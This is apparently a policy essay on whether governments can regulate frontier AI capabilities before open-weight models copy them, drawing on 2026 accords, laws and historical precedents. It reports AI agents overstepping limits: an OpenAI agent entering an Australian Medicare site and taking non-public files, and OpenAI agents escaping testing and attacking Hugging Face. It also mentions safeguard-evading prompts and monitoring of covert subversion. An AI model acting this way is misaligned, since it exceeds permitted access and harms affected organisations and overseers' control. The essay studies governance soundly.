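On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

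The accord covers models in training, which matters because a developer's lead starts before release. It needed no vote, and it could influence companies immediately. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could comply while testing for different dangers at different levels of difficulty. The signatories promise to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the detailed standards have yet to be written.

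The accord also leaves out important developers. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology evolves.

In July 2023, seven American companies similarly agreed to test their models internally and externally before release. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that the Biden administration promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later but has since been revoked. More than three years after the companies' agreement, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Voluntary promises may lengthen m for the binding rule meant to replace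 them if they make legislation seem less urgent. They can also shorten it by giving lawmakers working practices to copy, and both effects are hard to measure.

#### Codes and industry standards

A code of practice can have more force than a voluntary accord if a law backs it. Europe's code for general-purpose models took about nine months to write and came out in July 2025. Companies may refuse to sign it, but they must still meet the AI Act's duties and show in some other way that they do. The code would have taken far longer if lawmakers had not already spent over three years on the Act, and even nine months is long compared with the developers' lead.

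Companies can adopt industry standards at any time. The National Law Review analysis advises them to align their risk management with the frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because federal requirements are likely to resemble these, and mentions the international standard ISO 42001 as another option. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general but sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Standards bodies can also be slow, as CEN and CENELEC showed.

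Of these measures, the ones that were both quick and binding used powers that lawmakers had already created. Biden's reporting duty relied on a 1950 defence law, and the order against Anthropic relied on export control law. Emergency powers and codes also depend on earlier legislation. This suggests that governments should create the legal powers in advance, because that is the slow part, and leave only their use for when a capability appears.

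### Can one law cover later capabilities?

The largest spenders usually reach the next capability first as well, so leads recur. The timing test does not account for this because it assumes a separate rule for each capability. A law that comes too late for one generation of models may be in force before the next, which is probably the best reply to the objection that parliaments are slow.

Suppose frontier developers reach dangerous capability A in January 2027, B in January 2028 and C in January 2029, and open-weight models reach each one four months later. Regulators learn of A after one month and begin work on a law for frontier developers, which takes effect two years later, in February 2029 (author's example).

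| Capability | Frontier developers reach it | Open-weight models reach it | What the law can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | May 2027 | Binds 21 months after A has spread |
| B | January 2028 | May 2028 | Binds 9 months after B has spread |
| C | January 2029 | May 2029 | Binds 3 months before C spreads |

The law fails badly as a response to A, but it covers three of the four months of C's lead and would cover the whole lead for a capability that arrived in 2030. Once the law exists, m and b are both zero and the test becomes d ≤ L, so regulators only need to find out about a new capability and apply the existing rule before the lead ends. They could do this even if leads became shorter, as long as developers reported quickly.

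The number of capabilities a government misses depends on how often new ones appear. If one arrived every four months instead of every year, six would spread before the same law took effect (author's arithmetic). Faster research would therefore make delay more harmful and make it more useful to have a law already in place.

California's SB 53 had been binding for three months when Anthropic announced Mythos, so the state already had a framework for frontier developers when the most alarming hacking capability to date appeared. The EU gained the power to enforce its duties for general-purpose models in August 2026, while open-weight models still trailed Mythos in hacking. Both laws were slow relative to their original proposals, but they were in place before that lead ran out.

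SB 53 was in place in time, but it is not demanding. Bullock calls it a light-touch law and considers that a virtue, but he points out that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers the required items with little substance. He thinks xAI does roughly this. The Trump administration also treated the existing rules as insufficient when it turned to export controls in June. The case supports the claim that an earlier law can apply to a later capability, but it gives little evidence that such a law will do much to address that capability.

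OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. The June blueprint proposes that Congress take over the requirements that California, New York and Illinois have in common, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The plan would then strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and eventually require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline for finishing the evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway.

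The time limit would protect developers from endless review, but an understaffed evaluator would lose its say when several companies release models at once. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on its new duties gradually, as it gains staff and money. That is sensible for a new institution, but it lengthens b, and OpenAI itself says the capabilities that need evaluating are already appearing. Congress could reduce this problem by funding CAISI before it settles the rest of the bill. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

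### What the recurring lead leaves out

The reply doesn't apply to capabilities that spread before the law existed. In the example, anyone with enough hardware can download A from May 2027 and B from May 2028, and a rule that binds frontier developers from 2029 won't make either unavailable. How much this matters depends on which capability is the most dangerous. If A only made minor fraud easier and C made it possible to build a biological weapon, the law would have come in time for the most serious danger. If the order were reversed, being able to regulate C would do little to support the proponents' argument.

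Nobody knows in advance the order in which dangerous capabilities will appear. Capabilities tend to grow, so later ones may well be more dangerous, which supports the reply. But the first dangerous capability in one field may appear at the same time as the third in another, so a government that has learned a great deal from models that can hack could still have little experience with biological risks.

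Rules also become outdated. Lawmakers drafted the AI Act for particular uses of AI and had to add general-purpose models before it passed. The FRONTIER Act was redrafted within months. According to Lau and colleagues, the new draft adds disclosure and auditing duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors. Trahan evidently no longer thought the July text dealt with this well enough. If Congress had passed the bill in July, she would now have to amend a law rather than redraft a bill.

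A rule written for one AI capability may not suit a later one. For example, a duty to test models before public release addresses the danger that customers will misuse them. It doesn't address a model that is dangerous while its developer uses it internally, perhaps to speed up research, and possibly months before release. The more specific a rule is, the more likely it is to miss the next capability. A broad duty to assess and control catastrophic risk will last longer, but companies and courts will disagree about what it requires.

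### The Collingridge dilemma

This is a version of an older problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from the roads.

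The governance window argument assumes that there is a period when testers can study a capability because a frontier developer already has it, and a few companies can still control it because it has not yet spread. Hacking fits this description fairly well, because testers can check whether a model can break into a simulated network before any criminal uses it on a real one.

Other harms may not appear until millions of people use a system. If AI advice slowly made people worse at their jobs, for example, tests before release would probably not reveal it. Regulators would learn of the harm only through wide use, after the window had closed. The argument is therefore stronger for dangers that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory than for those that depend on how society adapts.

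Once in wide use, open-weight models are even harder to control than the cars in Collingridge's example. Changing the design of cars was costly, but governments could require the changes in new cars and eventually get the old ones off the road, whereas nobody can recall the copies of a published model. This is a reason to act earlier, with less evidence, than one would for most technologies. Acting early also makes mistakes more likely, because the early evidence may concern a problem that turns out to be minor, as dust did for cars.

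Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. An early rule then does less damage if it proves wrong, and regulators can strengthen it as they learn more. Several features of recent AI laws follow this approach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concentrate on disclosure and incident reports. These requirements cost a company relatively little if the feared danger never appears, and they help the state learn whether the danger is real. FRONTIER's emergency orders would expire unless the government justified them again.

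A legislature can also keep a rule adjustable by setting the general duty and letting an agency change the details. Bullock considers this the main advantage of a federal law over Illinois's SB 315, which gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock fears they will pick the ones that cause the least trouble. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of lax auditors.

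Changing a rule under delegated powers is much faster than passing a law, but it may still be too slow. If later changes to the FRONTIER Act's rules took the same 180 days as the first rules, and regulators learned of a capability after one month, a revised rule would be ready after about seven months (author's arithmetic). That is shorter than a nine-month lead but much longer than a four-month one. Lawsuits could add delay, and Bullock notes that courts have lately been sceptical when agencies interpret their powers broadly. An agency could draft rules for several possible capabilities in advance, as Wiener had in effect done with SB 1047, and start the formal process as soon as one of those capabilities appeared.

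Regulators may also be able to adjust thresholds only in the wrong direction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds that determine which developers it covers, but the summary from Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models grow past today's limits without becoming dangerous. But as training becomes more efficient, a given capability needs less compute, and some dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Congress would then have to pass a new law to cover them.

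Flexible rules do not always become stricter when the evidence calls for it. The EU used its ability to revise the AI Act to postpone duties, and Colorado removed some altogether. Under the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on the Commerce Department. When Bullock wrote in July, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Writing detailed requirements into the law would protect them from an unwilling official, but they would become outdated, as the AI Act did. A possible compromise is for the law to set minimum duties that the agency can add to but not weaken. However, that would make mistaken early duties harder to remove, which is the risk Collingridge wanted to avoid.

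## Have earlier technological leads been used to set rules?

Earlier technological leads gave rule-makers time but did not guarantee that they would succeed. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, yet it failed to get an international agreement to control them. Biologists and the agency that funded them did have rules for recombinant DNA within two years of pausing the riskiest experiments. In the 1990s, the American government used export controls to influence what encryption the rest of the world could buy, but it largely dropped those controls once foreign companies were selling strong encryption too.

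### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The American lead was four years over the Soviet Union, its main rival, seven over Britain, an ally that had helped to build the first bomb, and 19 over China.

American officials soon began to plan for the end of the monopoly. In January 1946, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose expert advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed that March, predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, whatever the United States did. It proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make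 explosives. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants of their own.

The proposed authority would have controlled atomic energy through uranium. No other natural substance can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits are rare, so inspectors would know what to look for and roughly where. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The United States would also have to share some of its secrets, because other countries could not discuss the plan without them. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought this might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. Anthropic faced a similar choice about what to disclose in 2026, when it redacted METR's evidence about Anthropic's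 faster research.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. But one of the first steps would be a survey of uranium resources, including those of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then pull out, having given up little. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect.

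That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The American monopoly lasted another 32 months (author's arithmetic), so the plan did not fail for lack of time.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, reports Gromyko's view forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. American officials wanted the bomb as a defence against the larger Soviet army. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans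 would also have exposed Soviet secrets. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they felt little urgency.

The CIA also overestimated how long the lead would last. Its analysts estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). By July 1948 the analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. They trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed little good uranium in the Soviet Union, and they believed that Western ore purchases and export controls had cut off other supplies. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

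Evidence suggested that the analysts were wrong. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts preferred the geological figures. They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies and published American information, and knew that a bomb would work. Anyone who estimates an AI developer's lag only from the chips it is known to have could make a similar error.

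The United States did pass a domestic law during its monopoly. Congress began considering bills on atomic energy in October 1945, and the Atomic Energy Act became law the following August, creating a civilian commission to run the country's nuclear facilities. The process took ten months, less time than any of the AI laws in the previous chapter took to become binding. A domestic law doesn't need a rival's consent, so the Act is a closer precedent for regulating American AI companies than the Baruch Plan is. However, the government already owned the nuclear programme, whereas AI companies can lobby against a law, challenge it in court or move some of their work abroad.

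#### The treaty that came later

The lasting international rule was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, almost 19 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together because both had the bomb and neither wanted it to spread. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, they could get civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries with weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and India refused to give up the option of building a bomb.

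Before the treaty, American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. By 2008, only five more had done so, including South Africa, which later gave its weapons up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). It is unclear how much of this was due to the treaty. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard think many more countries would have the bomb without it. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives it some credit but thinks leaders' efforts to stay in power may have mattered more. Before anyone signed the treaty, a State Department analyst noticed that a country could legally develop most of what it needed for a bomb, then withdraw and build one quickly.

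The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports the governance window argument. Nuclear weapons have never become widely available, so governments still had time to set rules in 1968, and they did. But the weapons stayed scarce because every new nuclear power had to obtain its own uranium or plutonium and build its own bombs. A second AI developer, by contrast, can give its model to everyone by publishing the parameters. AI regulators may therefore not get anything like the two decades that passed between the first Soviet bomb and the treaty.

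### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. They hoped to produce drugs such as insulin this way, but some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. The lead belonged to a small community of scientists, many of them American, who mostly knew one another. Researchers published their methods, and no company or country had the technique to itself.

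These scientists warned of the risks themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so that October. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that most were American scientists, but that companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended.

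The participants could not measure many of the hazards without doing the experiments they were worried about. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical containment, which used equipment and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which used weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. The NIH advisory committee first met immediately after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter (author's arithmetic).

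The guidelines had force because a university that ignored them could lose its NIH grants, so the agency could regulate most academic laboratories without a new law. It had no such power over companies that used their own money, although they could choose to comply. Congress considered bills that would have covered private laboratories but passed none. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, discusses those bills in his memoir's chapters on 1977 and 1978 and describes the controversy as winding down between 1979 and 1981.

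By then, many more laboratories were using the technique and the feared epidemics had not happened. The NIH loosened its guidelines as researchers learned more. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since the agency began with strict rules that it could easily change. Whether the guidelines prevented any harm is less clear. If the experiments were never very dangerous, the biologists set their standards in time, but there was little harm to prevent. The case supports premise 3 of the governance window argument, that institutions can act within the lead, much more strongly than premise 4, that the standards go on reducing harm.

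Like the biologists, frontier AI developers are often the first to see a danger, and some have asked for rules. But most of them depend on investors and customers, not on government grants, and a company that pauses may lose business to a rival. Berg's colleagues also competed with one another, but the biotechnology industry had barely begun. The dangers also differ. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the purpose of Asilomar was to manage the risk that researchers would unintentionally create harmful or deadly pathogens. AI models can also be misused deliberately, and a criminal who downloads one to attack a hospital lacks the incentive that careful researchers have to follow safety rules.

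### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the mid-twentieth century, governments had a near-monopoly on advanced encryption. That began to change in the 1970s, when academics and businesses started serious research of their own. The American government tried to slow the spread of encryption abroad, partly because strong encryption would make it harder to intercept foreign communications.

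The US government used export licences to control encryption. Until 1996 it classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell strong products abroad. Many sold weaker versions instead, and the international versions of some web browsers used 40-bit keys. The government later allowed 56-bit keys more widely. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one (author's arithmetic). Even so, 56-bit encryption was already weak when the government relaxed the limit, according to the trade journalist Chalmers.

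The government also used the licences to promote a standard. In late 1996 it moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed companies to export stronger encryption if it had "key recovery", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Key recovery would let the authorities obtain the key to a message. The government began to retreat from this requirement in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a technical review, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

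By then, customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Computerwoche reports that some firms had moved their encryption work to countries such as Finland, Ireland and India, and that much of it stayed there after the rules changed. According to the think tank New America, experts in the mid-1990s projected that the controls could cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. Political pressure also contributed to the change. Technology companies and privacy groups had lobbied Congress for years, and several committees had considered bills to loosen the controls.

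The controls probably did delay strong encryption for ordinary users. The full-strength version of a browser was so much trouble to get that even many Americans used the weak international one. This left their messages and purchases less secure, while determined criminals or foreign governments could find better software. Restricting an AI model that finds security flaws could also make people less secure, if it keeps the model from those who would use it to repair their systems.

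Of the three cases, encryption is the most similar to a published open-weight model, since both are files that people can easily copy. It is a poor guide to what happens before a model is published, because a few skilled programmers could write strong encryption software on ordinary computers from published research. Governments therefore had no equivalent of today's controls on AI chips.

### Where AI fits

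Frontier AI combines features of all three technologies.

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Strong encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials outsiders can watch | Uranium and large plants | Few, since ordinary laboratories could do the work | None beyond ordinary computers | Advanced chips and data centres, but not copied files |
| Ease of copying | Each country needs its own materials and plants | Trained biologists can repeat published methods | Anyone can copy the software | Hard to train, but easy to copy once published |
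| Early owners | Governments | Mostly publicly funded scientists | Governments, then also companies and academics | Companies |
| Number of actors | One country in 1945, five by 1964 | A small research community | A few governments, then many companies and programmers | A handful at the frontier, with more close behind |

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe warned that AI would be harder to control internationally than nuclear technology. Companies were already using it around the world, and outsiders could not verify its development as easily as they could detect a nuclear test. They also pointed out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. They saw no comparable point for AI, so a leading country might never feel it had enough of an advantage to stop. Diplomats in 1946 also knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while AI regulators may have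 to act before a disaster that everyone can see.

Three famous cases cannot show how often leads produce rules, because historians are more likely to study leads that somebody tried to use to set rules than those that ended before anyone proposed one. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time. But they do show that a long lead is not sufficient, since the Baruch Plan failed with more than two and a half years of the monopoly left. Rules also do not always arrive too late. The NIH guidelines came while the research community was still small.

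The cases also suggest that rule-makers do best when they control something others need. Biologists needed grants, and many countries wanted the civilian nuclear technology that came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American encryption companies needed export licences, but the government lost much of its influence when their customers could buy elsewhere. Baruch had nothing to offer Stalin that he wanted more than his own bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, a government may have considerable power over developers that need its market, its chips or its permission to operate, and much less over a foreign company that can publish a model without any of these.

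## Can regulators see and act on what the leaders have?

Once a suitable law is in force, the time a government has to act depends mainly on how soon it learns what a developer has built. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after the release. The company's lead is six months, but a regulator who first hears of the model on release day has only four months to act. If the company shows the government the model a month before release, the regulator has five.

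### Models that stay inside the company

The first two months in this example are a period of internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They wrote the report for Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, and they expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company may gain more from using a model that can do their work than from selling access to it. The three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 are consistent with this, although a company may also hold a model back because it is unsafe or unfinished.

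Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use as well as public release. Regulators may therefore have more authority over internal models than it first appears, but a company could challenge that reading of "deploy" in court.

Stix and colleagues wanted companies to give selected government agencies a description of each advanced system's abilities and safeguards before using it internally. In return, governments could offer access to energy and help with security. Developers need these things, so the offer would give them a reason to cooperate, as grants gave biologists a reason to follow their field's safety rules in the 1970s.

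Outsiders have since examined such models at least once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The pilot showed that an outside group can examine four rival companies in the same month, but no law required the companies to take part.

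### How late were the reports in 2026?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that emails and text messages later presented to the Australian parliament show who knew about the breach and when. The table uses Australian dates, which put the breach on 19 June (author's arithmetic for the days).

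| Date | Who learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet, though OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff, who noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | 88 |
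| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

The 92-day delay would use up about three-quarters of a four-month lead. OpenAI was responsible for most of it, and the government for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then treated the breach as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, and its security chief did not think to involve the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to specify who receives the report, because otherwise the people who understand AI may be among the last to hear.

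OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

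OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look for other incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, which involved searching about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

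Reporting has become faster since then. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. If every developer did the same, the delay in reporting known incidents would be tiny compared with the lead. But a company can report only what its monitors detect, and an incident reveals only part of what a model can do, so a regulator has to test the model to learn the rest.

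### Early access and people who can use it

Governments have tested models before release for about two years. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first joint test by the American and British institutes, whose results came out in November 2024. The institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that users could trick it into giving answers that its safeguards should have blocked. They also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, in the days before its planned publication.

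All of this depends on voluntary agreements, and the American institute, CAISI, has since weakened. It is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could suppress unwelcome findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

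The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI's review of its own incidents would use up that sum in less than 20 days (author's arithmetic). Some of the testing methods also don't exist yet. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts in the real world. If an agent books a flight, for example, a tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

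The White House's voluntary testing framework could bring in other agencies. But it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it works.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered a partial substitute for government testers: embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and can use some of its internal systems. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging "employee-like access" for evaluators at his company.

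In the past, evaluators usually saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it benefits from the practice it recommends, but its point about timing is correct because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

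Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Even so, Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment of automated research.

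OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Many safety researchers said the terms fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

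*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's conditions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but didn't keep Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest of the four projects, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

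| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access and no veto on findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
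| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners had already set out the minimum they thought embedded evaluation needs to be credible. They said evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the second condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

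Regulators who have to wait for these evaluators' public reports also get information slowly. Apollo's project alone lasts as long as the average lead over open-weight models on general benchmarks. An evaluator who found a dangerous capability in the first week would need permission to tell the government straight away. Otherwise, followers might have the capability too by the time the government learned of it.

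### Reporting duties and the power to intervene

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the US federal government still relies mostly on requests. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October 2026, CAISSI and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies want companies to tell them when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. They also ask about near misses, which could warn a regulator before anyone outside the company is harmed.

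Companies say they would accept a legal duty to report incidents. Lehane supports federal reporting of serious incidents and prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model has entered. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon told the Sydney inquiry that OpenAI would welcome it. A legal deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, since after OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, the company took at least 29 days to tell the government (author's arithmetic).

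A regulator who receives a report in time still needs the power to act on it, and the White House accord provides none. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" put controls and audits in place. They use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. CFIUS's own agreements with companies have to be verifiable and enforceable by law, so the American government already knows how to write stricter agreements.

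California has used its general laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September, later issued a subpoena, and sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to test and develop its models safely. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoena with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

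Whoever is right, the suit came four months after the attack, and any court order will come later. A lawsuit can punish a company and may change how it tests its next models, but it is too slow to stop a release.

### Help from other governments

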